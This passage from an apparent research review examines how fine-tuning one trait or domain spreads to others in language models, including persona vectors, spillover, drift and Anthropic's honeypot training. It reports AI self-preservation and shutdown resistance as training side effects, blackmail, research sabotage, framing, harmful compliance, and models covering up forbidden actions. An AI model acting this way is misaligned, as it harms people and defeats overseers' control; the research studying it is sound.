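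Similarity between written descriptions of traits barely predicted how training one trait would affect another, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between examples of behaviour predicted this much better, even though the same program processed both kinds of text. The best methods based on activations reached 0.45. Values that sound alike may therefore have little effect on each other, and a developer probably can't predict which values will affect each other by reading through a list for overlaps.

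The similarity of two values is the same in both directions, but training on honesty may affect tact differently from how training on tact affects honesty. To find out how much this limits the predictors, Liu and colleagues correlated the generalization scores with a symmetric version of themselves, which gave a ceiling of 0.89. If the symmetric version averages each score with the score for the opposite direction, as is usual, half of every average is the original score, so even random numbers would give about 0.71. A ceiling of 0.89 would then correspond to a correlation of only about 0.58 between the two directions, which makes the effects less symmetric than the ceiling suggests. Still, 0.45 is far below the ceiling, so asymmetry is not the main reason that the predictions fall short.

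Ranking all pairs of values by the similarity of their persona vectors also gave similar results across models, with an average correlation of 0.84 between two models' rankings. The researchers then trained one model separately on each of 64 sets of six values. The more similar a set's persona vectors were, the better the trained model kept to its values after a message contradicting them was inserted into the conversation as if the model had written it (correlation 0.43). Similarity between the values' descriptions didn't significantly predict this.

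### Spillover between 24 traits

Hunter and colleagues studied a wider mix of traits, including spitefulness and claiming to be sentient. They tried to strengthen each trait in four ways:

- a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation
- eight examples in the prompt
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 examples
- reinforcement learning, with a judge model's rating of the trait as the reward

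The experiments used Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (the network before its developer trained it to be an assistant), and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

The judge rated responses from 0 to 100. Before averaging the ratings, the researchers converted each one into a share $q$ and took its logit, $\log \frac{q}{1-q}$, which stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 95 to 99 counts about eight times as much as a rise from 50 to 54. The spillover from trait A to trait B is the change in B's average logit after A is strengthened, divided by B's standard deviation. Spillover was typically about a quarter as large as the change in the targeted trait.

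The table shows how well different forecasts predicted the spillover from supervised fine-tuning.

| Forecast based on | ρ |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait, on the same model | 0.58 |
| Drift (the average effect of training the other traits) | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same trait and model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's predictions | about 0.35 |
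| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between human personality traits | 0.32 |
| The model's predictions about itself | about 0.24 |
| The effect in the other direction, from B to A | 0.18 |

The four best forecasts in the table all came from experiments rather than from reasoning about the traits. Claude Opus 5.5 made its forecasts with access to the definitions, test questions and scoring rules, but not the results. Hunter and colleagues also gave it various theories of generalization to apply, and none clearly improved on its own judgment. For the forecast based on human personality, they matched each trait to the closest human one and assumed traits that occur together in people would rise together in a model.

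The models were slightly worse than Claude at predicting their own changes. When asked only whether a trait would rise, fall or stay the same, they were right 60% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude.

The 0.71 suggests that a developer could test a dataset on a small model before using it on a large one. But all three models trained on the same examples, so quirks of those examples may explain some of the agreement. In an earlier experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on ordinary answers by other models, without targeting any trait. When Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, Llama's traits shifted towards Qwen's, and the shifts had a correlation of 0.90 with the original differences between the two models. The correlation was 0.71 with answers by GPT-4.1-mini and no better than chance with answers by a Nemotron model. The choice of which model writes the examples can therefore affect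 traits that the examples are not about.

Putting examples in the prompt takes less compute but is a less dependable trial. It predicted the effects of fine-tuning well for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B (0.67) but poorly for the finished assistant (0.16), which developers would more often want to know about.

### Drift towards the base model

The drift forecast for a trait is its average change over the runs that trained other traits. It leaves out the run being forecast and makes no use of what that run was training:

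$$\hat{S}(A \to B) = \text{average of } S(A' \to B) \text{ over } A' \neq A, B$$

A forecaster who knows that someone fine-tuned the model, but not on which trait, can therefore predict as well as one who tests the trait with a system prompt.

On average, a training run made Qwen3.5-9B more likely to claim sentience (+0.72) and comply with harmful requests (+0.56), and reduced its care for the user (−0.99). Fine-tuning on data meant to teach no particular trait shifted these three traits in the same directions, but much less.

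Hunter and colleagues compared this drift with the differences between the finished assistant and its base model, and found a correlation of 0.88 across the 24 traits. The correlation was still 0.72 after they adjusted for the tendency of extreme scores to move towards the middle. One interpretation is that almost any fine-tuning undoes some of the training that turned the base model into an assistant. If so, a developer could forecast part of the drift by comparing the two versions, without training anything. The evidence so far comes from a single model.

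### Harmless traits that raised harmful ones

Some of the largest side effects came from traits a developer might well want. The changes below are averages, and each was positive in all three models.

| Trait trained | Trait that rose | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming sentience | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Willingness to take risks | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.65 |
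| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

The average run already raised compliance by 0.56 in Qwen3.5-9B, so much of the effect in the second row might be drift that would have appeared with other training too. So the effect may not show that a cooperative model goes along with whatever people ask. Cooperation training also made the models less agreeable and less caring towards the user, the opposite of what we would expect from human psychology, and drift may explain some of that as well. The developer ends up with a more compliant model whatever the cause, but if the cause is drift, training a different trait would not avoid the problem.

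Many effects were also one-sided. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism left honesty and humility almost unchanged (−0.08). With supervised fine-tuning, training a model to be power-seeking, for example, and checking which other traits rise is a poor way to find risky traits, as the correlation of 0.18 in the earlier table shows. With reinforcement learning, the correlation was 0.56.

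### Why 0.45 and 0.71 are not comparable

These two figures come from different forecasting tasks, so they don't show that trying the training on other models works better than persona vectors. Liu and colleagues forecast forced choices between 66 mostly desirable values, while Hunter and colleagues forecast ratings of 24 traits that include narcissism and spite. A rank correlation depends on which pairs are in the list, because the order is easier to get right when some effects are very large and others are close to zero than when all of them are about the same size.

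The forecasts also used different information. Persona vectors come from the model before training. The 0.71 comes from running the same fine-tuning on other models, so it includes any effects of the training method and examples.

Drift makes the comparison even harder because it can raise a trait's score whatever the developer trains, and a measure of similarity between two traits cannot represent this well. Liu and colleagues did not include drift among their predictors, and Hunter and colleagues left out persona vectors. Testing both on the same training runs would show which predicts better and whether persona vectors add anything once drift is accounted for.

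### Forecasts from the training data

Developers often start with a dataset and no particular trait in mind. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to forecast what a dataset would do without training on it. Their method averages the model's activations at the end of each training example to get a vector $\bar{h}$. While the untrained model answers test questions, it adds a multiple of this vector to the activations $a$ at every layer:

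$$\tilde{a} = a + \alpha \bar{h}$$

The resulting answers are the forecast. This took roughly a tenth to a quarter of the computing time of fine-tuning.

The hardest tests used examples that looked harmless but carried a hidden preference, even after both people and language models had screened out anything that seemed related to it. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite when asked questions such as what its favourite animal is.

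| Hidden preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method got the direction right in three cases, which is notable because a keyword search and a reading of the data by GPT-4o found nothing. But its forecast for Reagan was far too low, and its forecast for New York was in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also tried several values of α and reported the best result, which favors the method because a developer who hasn't trained the model yet can't tell which value is best.

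They also forecast how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers after training on each of four datasets. The forecasts were all within about eight percentage points of the actual rates, but they were higher for the two datasets of ordinary instructions than for the two datasets of code, when the reverse was true. The rank correlation over the four was −0.6. Four datasets are too few to judge the method, but this is a poor sign for using it to choose between datasets.

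Progress is hard to measure when researchers know of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) made 6,575 more in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They chose eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed, and searched for datasets of about 150 examples that would produce each one. In one of their methods, a program writes a description of a dataset, generates the examples, fine-tunes a small model on them and tests it, then makes small changes to the most successful descriptions and repeats the process. The search favoured ordinary-looking data that did not reveal its effect. One dataset consists of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

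Twenty-one machine learning researchers read some of the datasets and chose which of eight behaviours they expected each to produce. They were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, because most of the datasets produced several of the behaviours and any of them counted as correct. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was right 86% of the time. If only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counts as correct, the researchers were right 21% of the time and the model 57%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

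Resisting shutdown was an effect of 67% of the datasets in the study, so a forecaster who always gave that answer would have beaten the researchers without reading anything. When the model correctly predicted an effect other than the intended behaviour, that effect was usually resisting shutdown. This is another form of drift, in which some behaviours change after many kinds of training, and knowing which ones helps a forecaster a lot.

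These datasets are a harder test than ordinary training data because the search selected them partly for being hard to predict. Some did not reproduce their effects when Ye and colleagues trained on them again. Still, 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models they tried, as did 53% of the most surprising ones. Ye and colleagues also mention a case outside the laboratory, in which a set of business-skills data increased dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7 and Anthropic discovered the problem after deployment.

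### Does training select a character?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers the most ambitious explanation of these effects. It proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters from the text it first trains on, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. Fine-tuning on one trait would then change others because the examples are evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. Someone who secretly adds vulnerabilities to other people's code is probably malicious in other ways, unlike someone who writes insecure code for a class that asked for it.

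This fits Betley and colleagues' comparison, which is hard to explain by the content of the code alone. Hunter and colleagues' data also provide some support. Three groups of traits that tend to rise and fall together accounted for about half of the variation and were much the same in all three models. One group combines narcissism, power-seeking and claims of superintelligence, which would make sense as a description of a person. But human personality predicted only a modest part of the spillover.

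Spillover also depends on the training method, which is harder to reconcile with the persona account. If strengthening a trait just selected a character who has it, the method shouldn't matter much. But the spillovers from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same trait in the same model had a correlation of only 0.42. Random variation between runs can't fully explain this, because spillovers from the same method correlated more strongly even across different models (0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.63 for reinforcement learning). Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona account is partly right but far from complete.

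The account could still hold if fine-tuning and reinforcement learning select different characters who share the trait. This is plausible because the two methods give the model different evidence. Fine-tuning uses 50 responses, mostly written by another model, which show a whole manner of speaking along with the trait. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and the reward depends only on the trait. But this explanation gives up much of the theory's predictive power unless someone can say beforehand which character a given dataset and method will select.

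Li and colleagues object more strongly. They used a system prompt to tell models to act evil and found that the average correlation between the harmfulness of the answers and their distance from the training data was only −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning does not switch the model to a generally evil persona. But the correlation under the evil prompt varied widely between models. It was +0.69 for one and −0.66 for another, and fine-tuning the second model gave almost the same correlation as prompting it.

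Their other evidence is more convincing. They rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. These changes, and a similar one to a third dataset, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. They also looked for the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to misalignment. Two models trained on different kinds of bad advice had similar directions, but the direction for insecure code was nearly unrelated to the one for medical advice. Removing the medical-advice direction from a model trained on bad medical advice lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.3%.

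If both datasets had brought out the same evil character, removing the direction for one should have reduced the misalignment from the other. The results are consistent with several bad characters, or with one that appears mainly in contexts resembling its training data. In either case, a forecaster would need to know the format and subject of the training data as well as the character it suggests.

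## Forecasting out-of-domain behaviour from in-domain behaviour

Persona vectors and activation distances forecast behaviour from a measure of similarity. Another method uses results from models already tested in two domains to predict how the next model will do, without needing such a measure.

Suppose the audit firm has trained twenty versions of its assistant on company accounts. The firm measures how often each version reports errors in new accounts and in hospital logs, and fits a line relating the two rates. It can then test a twenty-first version on accounts alone and use the line to estimate how often that version will report errors in hospital logs.

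### The probit transform

Percentages rarely follow a straight line because they can't go below 0 or above 100, so researchers first convert them with the probit transform, $\Phi^{-1}$. On a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the area to the left of $z$. The probit transform converts that share back to $z$, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Like the logit, it stretches the ends of the scale.

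The line is then

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the rates in the training domain and the other domain, $a$ is the intercept and $b$ is the slope.

Suppose the firm's line has an intercept of −0.8 and a slope of 0.6, and the new version reports 90% of the errors in accounts. 90% converts to 1.28, so the forecast is 0.6 × 1.28 − 0.8 = −0.03, which converts back to 49%. The table adds two other cases. All the figures, including those here, are invented.

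| Errors reported in accounts | Probit | Forecast probit | Forecast for hospital logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.80 | 21% |
| 90% | 1.28 | −0.03 | 49% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 0.60 | 72% |

On this line, the last nine points of improvement in accounts come with 23 points in hospital logs.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) showed in *Accuracy on the Line* how often such lines appear. They trained over 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and tested them on data like their training data and on data that differed in some way. One test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and a later recreation of it. Models were less accurate on the recreation, but across 1,060 models the line had an R² of 0.997, meaning that it accounted for 99.7% of the variation in (probit-transformed) accuracy on the new photographs. For satellite images from later years, R²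 was 0.984.

Older theory gives only an upper limit on how much accuracy can change, based on the distance between the two distributions, so it could not have predicted such a regular drop.

Miller and colleagues suggest how a line could arise, using a simple model in which each of two classes forms a round cloud of points. The shift multiplies the separation between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and moves them in a random direction. When there are many dimensions, every linear classifier falls close to a line with a slope of α/γ. If the spread grows by half and the separation stays the same, the slope is 1/1.5, or 0.67. This works because the random movement is unrelated to what the classifiers learned. If the shift affects a feature that only some classifiers rely on, there is no reason to expect a line.

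### Lines that break or reverse

For tumour detectors, accuracy on tissue slides from the training hospitals had no clear linear relationship with accuracy on slides from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. Even simple noise could weaken the relationship. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs, R² was 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise varied in the same pattern as the photographs.

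A line can also slope downwards if models rely on a clue that becomes misleading, like the backgrounds in Waterbirds. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports reversals of this kind on the tumour slides and on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. Some earlier studies had missed them by comparing models only at the end of training and pooling networks with different starting points. When Teney and colleagues plotted their own tumour results that way, the reversal was no longer visible.

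Wrong labels can also cause accuracy in the training domain to correlate negatively with accuracy outside it. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained over 400 models on satellite images in which the region of the world was a misleading clue to the label, and corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. The correlation was negative among models that had memorized all the training labels, but positive when the labels were clean or training stopped before memorization. In a simpler simulation with noisy labels, more training data made the problem worse.

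Accuracy in the training domain can predict accuracy across a new domain as a whole, yet predict the reverse on a large part of it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 71,433 chest X-rays from a new hospital system. Across models, accuracy on these X-rays had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy in the training domain, but on 55,000 of them the correlation was −0.60. The models that were better in the training domain must have gained enough on the remaining X-rays to outweigh their losses on the 55,000. The researchers had searched for the images that would make the correlation as negative as possible, so we should expect a strongly negative figure. But they checked it on models that the search had not used, and random selections of images kept the positive correlation. In a set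 of sketches, the largest clearly reversed group was only 6% of the images.

These failures make the many good lines in the literature less reassuring. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, examined the leading benchmarks and concluded that most do not change the misleading clues in a way that would hurt a model relying on them. The audit firm is mainly worried about such a change, from welcome reports to unwelcome ones. If the versions that score best on accounts are those that best learned what pleases a supervisor, their line for unwelcome reports could slope downwards.

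### Unsafe and sycophantic advice

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) looked for linear relationships in the behaviour of fine-tuned language models. They wanted to predict how traits spread across domains, as in emergent misalignment. They measured the same trait in different domains, whereas the spillover studies measured how one trait affects another.

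They studied two personas, meaning consistent patterns of behaviour. The unsafe persona gives dangerous advice, such as telling a beginner skateboarder to start with big flights of stairs and skip protective gear. The sycophantic persona agrees with whatever the user believes, even if the user thinks they should answer a competitor's legal threat by sending over all the company's confidential information.

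The experiment had four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on examples of one persona in one domain. For the unsafe persona, this was medical advice or extreme sports, and for the sycophantic one, legal or medical advice.
2. Ask the model new questions from that domain and from others, such as cooking, home repairs (DIY) and cybersecurity for the unsafe persona.
3. Have another language model judge whether each answer shows the persona, and compute the rate for each domain.
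4. Repeat with different training settings and five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, then fit a line for each pair of domains.

The five models fell on roughly the same lines, even though they came from four families and one of them, Falcon Mamba, is not a Transformer. When all layers could change, R² was at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs of domains in the main comparison, and it was 0.97 for medical advice and DIY.

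The wide range of training settings probably improves these fits. Learning rates, which control the size of each training step, ran from a hundred-millionth to a hundredth, so some runs barely changed the model. Those runs show low rates of the behaviour in both domains, which makes it easier to fit a line. A developer choosing between several well-trained models would have a narrower range to work with.

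A harder test is to fit the line to four models and predict the fifth. An R² of 0 means the forecast does no better than always predicting the fifth model's average, and a negative value means it does worse.

| Forecasts for a left-out model | Unsafe | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Median R² | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Tests with negative R² | 7 of 50 | 0 of 40 |
| Median error, in percentage points | 10.1 | 9.9 |

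Sycophancy has a much higher R², but the typical errors in percentage points are almost the same. R² compares the errors with how much the left-out model's rates vary, so it can be low simply because those rates vary little. The worst R², −6.81, came from OLMo-3-7B trained on extreme sports and tested on cooking, where the error was 14.3 points. With an error of about 10 points, a developer could tell that unsafe advice is likely to spread widely, but not that it will be rare.

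Leaving out a whole family of models lowered the median R² only slightly, to 0.65 for unsafe advice and 0.92 for sycophancy.

### Moving along the line and changing its slope

In these experiments, gentler training mostly weakened a behaviour everywhere instead of confining it to its training domain. Lower learning rates and shorter training moved a model down the line, so it gave less unsafe advice in the new domain only because it had learned less in the old one. Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, and low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts the form that updates can take, left the line nearly unchanged. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, neither changed the slope for any domain by more than 0.13.

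In Brown and Young's maze model, longer training makes an agent value its goal more, and the value it places on other objects rises by a fixed fraction of that increase. Similarly, the learning rate may affect how much a language model learns but not what it learns, which would explain why behaviour in both domains rises and falls together.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that the slope depended on which layers they updated. They updated three neighbouring layers at a time and froze the rest. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to DIY, the slope was 0.63 when they updated the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated the last three. Updating the last three layers gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of domains for the unsafe persona, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models.

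A lower slope does not guarantee less unsafe advice, because the intercept matters too. So they also compared pairs of runs that updated different layers but gave unsafe advice at nearly the same rate in the training domain. Across all 1,450 comparisons, updating the last layers reduced the rate in other domains by a median of only 2 percentage points. But in many of these runs the model had hardly learned the behaviour. Where both runs gave unsafe advice at least half the time in the training domain, the median reduction was 28 points, and the run that updated the last layers had the lower rate in 94% of comparisons.

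Nobody knows why the later layers have this effect. The earlier or middle layers might hold a general idea of unsafe behaviour that the last layers can't easily change. The researchers looked for this idea by adding an "unsafe" direction to the activations of one layer at a time, without any training. This worked best in the middle layers, but the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. The result therefore isn't explained by which layers are best for pushing the model into unsafe behaviour.

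The choice of layers made almost no difference to sycophancy. With either the first or the last layers, the sycophancy rate in a new domain was about the same as in the training domain.

Limiting spread isn't always desirable either. In an experiment on answering questions about Wikipedia passages, updating later layers also gave lower slopes for accuracy on other kinds of text and other languages. The audit firm wants error reporting to spread from accounts to hospital logs, and training only the last layers could reduce that spread.

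### The slope as a measure of closeness

If a model behaves the same way in two domains, its line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The lines for sycophancy were close to this, so these models treat legal advice and sports advice as practically one domain. The slopes for unsafe advice were usually lower, meaning that a change in behaviour in the training domain had less effect elsewhere. We can therefore read the slope as a measure of how close two domains are for the learner, based on its behaviour rather than on dictionary definitions, human judgment or its activations.

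This distance between domains can depend on which one the model is trained on. OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.82 when trained on medical advice and tested on extreme sports, but only 0.16 in the reverse direction. The other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66 in the reverse direction, so the distance also depends on the model. It depends on the trait too, since sycophancy spread more readily than unsafe advice.

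Pretraining data seems to matter most for how language models' prediction errors on different datasets relate to each other. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) compared over 6,000 model checkpoints and found that changing the pretraining data substantially changed this relationship, while model size and optimizer settings hardly affected it. This makes it more surprising that five models with different pretraining shared roughly the same persona lines. However, the two studies measured different things, and fine-tuning on the same examples may have made the five models more alike.

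### The cost of calibration

To fit a line relating in-domain to out-of-domain rates of a behaviour, a developer needs several models with different rates, and labelled results for all of them in the new domain, so the method cannot forecast behaviour in a situation that nobody has sampled. It also requires the new model's rate in the training domain, so it can only give a forecast after training, whereas persona vectors can give one beforehand.

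Developers can sometimes forecast classifiers' accuracy in a new domain without labelled examples from it. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when classifiers' out-of-domain accuracy has a strong linear relationship with their in-domain accuracy, the rate at which pairs of them agree follows nearly the same line. Measuring agreement doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and when agreement doesn't follow a line, accuracy usually doesn't either. Developers still have to collect unlabelled examples from the new domain.

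For personas, a language model can do the labelling, but the results depend on its instructions. Under Mukherjee and colleagues' main instructions, 25.4% of answers about medicine and DIY counted as unsafe, compared with 4.3% of the same answers under a stricter set. Both sets produced lines with similar slopes, but a firm that calibrated its line with one set of instructions and tested its next model with another could get a badly wrong forecast.

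A line that predicts performance in one new domain is also weak evidence about performance in another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets. They checked whether a model that was more accurate on one dataset than its performance in the training domain predicted also beat the prediction on others. Depending on the model, beating the prediction on one dataset sometimes went with beating it on another and sometimes with falling short. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026), which studied prompts that ask a model to answer as a particular kind of person, similarly found that effects can be "predictable without being portable".

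The audit firm could fit one line for hospital logs and another for the assistant's own errors, but neither would apply to the assistant's own errors in hospital logs. To forecast that case without sampling from it, the firm would need to predict the line's slope and intercept, perhaps from the distance between the domains in the model's activations. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test whether any measure of similarity can predict these values.

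## Choosing training data so that good behaviour extends

The audit firm can forecast how its assistant will treat its own errors in hospital logs, and it could also choose training data that makes honest reporting of them more likely. An experiment at Anthropic suggests that training on examples that closely resemble the cases a developer worries about can improve a model's results on a test without improving its behaviour much elsewhere.

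### Cases like the test, or advice to someone else

In 2025, Anthropic placed language models in fictional scenarios where they could protect themselves or reach a goal by doing something unethical. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone up to 96% of the time. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used three such tests, called honeypots, to compare kinds of training data. In these tests, a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

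Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chat, but in the tests the model worked on its own with tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in this unfamiliar setting the model relied on what it had learned from pretraining text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

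They first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 new honeypots that closely resembled the tests, keeping only responses in which the model had behaved well. This helped surprisingly little. They then gave the model instructions about ethics and transparency while it wrote its responses, and removed the instructions before training. The new responses explained why the model was refusing to do wrong, and training on them worked much better.

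In another dataset, "difficult advice", the user faces the dilemma instead of the assistant. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or getting around oversight, and the assistant gives careful advice. In one example, a security specialist at a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to do more without human approval. The assistant has nothing at stake and only has to answer the question.

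| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour, average of three tests |
|---|---|
| No further training | 22% |
| Honeypots with good behaviour, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Honeypots with good behaviour and ethical reasoning, about 29 million tokens | 3% |
| The same kind of data, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice therefore worked as well on the honeypot tests as 28 times as much text about nearly identical situations. On a separate automated audit, which looks for a wider range of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice had the best overall score, whereas training on honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour. A developer who looked only at the honeypot tests would have thought the two models equally safe.

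Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on honeypots, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on honeypots. This is weaker evidence because the two models differ in many other ways.

### Shared structure, reasons or better answers?

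The advice and the tests differ a great deal on the surface, but they have the same abstract structure, in which someone has a reasonable goal, a rule stands in the way, and breaking the rule would achieve the goal. The datasets also differed in other ways, so we can't conclude that structural overlap matters more than surface overlap.

The amount of data can't explain the result, since the advice dataset was much smaller. Kutasov and colleagues also repeated some comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset and got similar results.

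The quality of the answers explains much more. In the last step of making the advice dataset, Claude was given the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote each answer. Without that step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time, barely less than with no further training, so the structure of the dilemma was not enough by itself. When an earlier step that improved the users' questions was left out instead, the rate was 2%.

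The 19% also makes the honeypots look better than they do in the table. Before the rewriting, the advice came from a model with temporary instructions, much like the honeypot answers that brought misbehaviour down to 3%. So when the answers were written in roughly the same way, the data that resembled the test reduced misbehaviour far more. That comparison is also imperfect, because the honeypot dataset was about ten times larger and the instructions were different. A fairer experiment would apply the same rewriting to equal amounts of both kinds of data.

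Kutasov and colleagues emphasize reasons. The fall from 15% to 3% supports this emphasis, because the model behaved well in both sets of honeypot responses but discussed ethics at length only in the second. But the temporary instructions also told the model to be open and to leave final decisions to people, so they may have changed more than its explanations. Removing the reasons from the best advice but keeping the recommendations would show how much the reasons contribute.

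Surface features mattered as well. In a separate experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning on chats in which users made harmful requests. They added tool descriptions to some of the chats and made the system prompts more varied, but left the requests unchanged. The tools were useless for the task, but the model still improved somewhat faster on the honeypot tests, perhaps because the chats now looked more like those tests. The more varied prompts could also explain some of the gain.

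### Documents and stories about well-behaved AIs

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on text that contained no demonstrations for the assistant to copy. Claude wrote documents about its constitution in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The researchers then trained the models on general chat so they could act as assistants. With a large set of documents and many stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This experiment had a different starting point and measured only blackmail, so the 19% cannot be compared with the 1% for advice.

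Many of the stories described ordinary but difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. The stories narrated the character's thoughts and feelings as well as its actions. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

Structural overlap doesn't easily explain this, because a story about staying calm in an argument has little in common with a chance to sabotage research. The persona selection account fits better. If a model in an unfamiliar situation draws on its idea of how AIs behave, stories can change that idea without resembling the situation. But the researchers don't know which part of the stories matters. They wrote many of them to show good mental health, and any stories about kind AIs might have worked just as well.

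The improvement also lasted through further training. A smaller model that was trained on the documents, and then trained with reinforcement learning to be more harmless, stayed ahead of a model that had not been trained on them.

### How often does alignment training generalize?

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 was trained on similar scenarios, so its score is weak evidence of generalization. The later models' scores are better evidence, though Anthropic also improved other parts of their training.

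Seven months later, Lindsey, who leads interpretability research at the same company, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey says that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts, and also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

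The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found data that generalized after trying many versions of their datasets, several of which did poorly. They also had a test for which version was working.

More recent evidence suggests that a good test makes a large difference. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to fix ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But all ten problems already had public benchmarks, and Lindsey is also concerned about behaviour that nobody has thought to measure.

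### Broadening the training set

If narrow data produces narrow behaviour, a natural remedy is to train on a wider range of situations. One alignment proposal would add kinds of decision that ordinary assistants seldom face, such as whether to evade human control, what to do with a great deal of power, and how to think about their own goals. It would also vary details that should not affect the model's behaviour, such as the setting, the length of the conversation and how much room the model has to reason.

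This is the same idea as the coverage formula for human induction, which favours examples spread across a category. But that formula requires a measure of similarity, and nobody knows which dimensions a language model uses to tell situations apart. A model may represent both honesty in general and honesty when someone can check, and examples of honesty could strengthen either one. A thousand examples that look varied to a developer would not help separate the two if someone could check the answer in all of them. Randomizing the coin's position worked in CoinRun because the researchers already knew that position was the problem.

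Training data also can't cover every combination of features. Ten features with two values each give 1,024 combinations, and real conversations differ in far more than ten ways. Spreading the same number of examples over all the combinations leaves very few for each.

Unusual scenarios carry two further risks. They may look artificial, so the model could learn to behave well when a situation looks like a test. And if a developer trains a model to say it has one goal while the rest of its training rewards another, a model that reasons well may notice the conflict and resolve it in a way the developer doesn't want.

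### The system prompt used in training

Developers can easily control the system prompt, and they often put the same one before every training example. The choice of prompt can determine how far the trained behaviour spreads. For instance, OpenAI rewarded metaphors about creatures in training with a system prompt for a nerdy personality, and its chatbot began mentioning goblins in other conversations too.

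Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tried to predict when this happens. They trained two small open models on four behaviours, including mentioning goblins and cheating on coding tests. For each behaviour they used 15 different system prompts, one at a time, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. They then tested every model under the other prompts. If $B(s)$ is how often the behaviour appears under prompt $s$, and $s_{\text{tr}}$ is the training prompt, then

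$$\text{narrowness} = B(s_{\text{tr}}) - \text{average of } B(s) \text{ over the other prompts}$$

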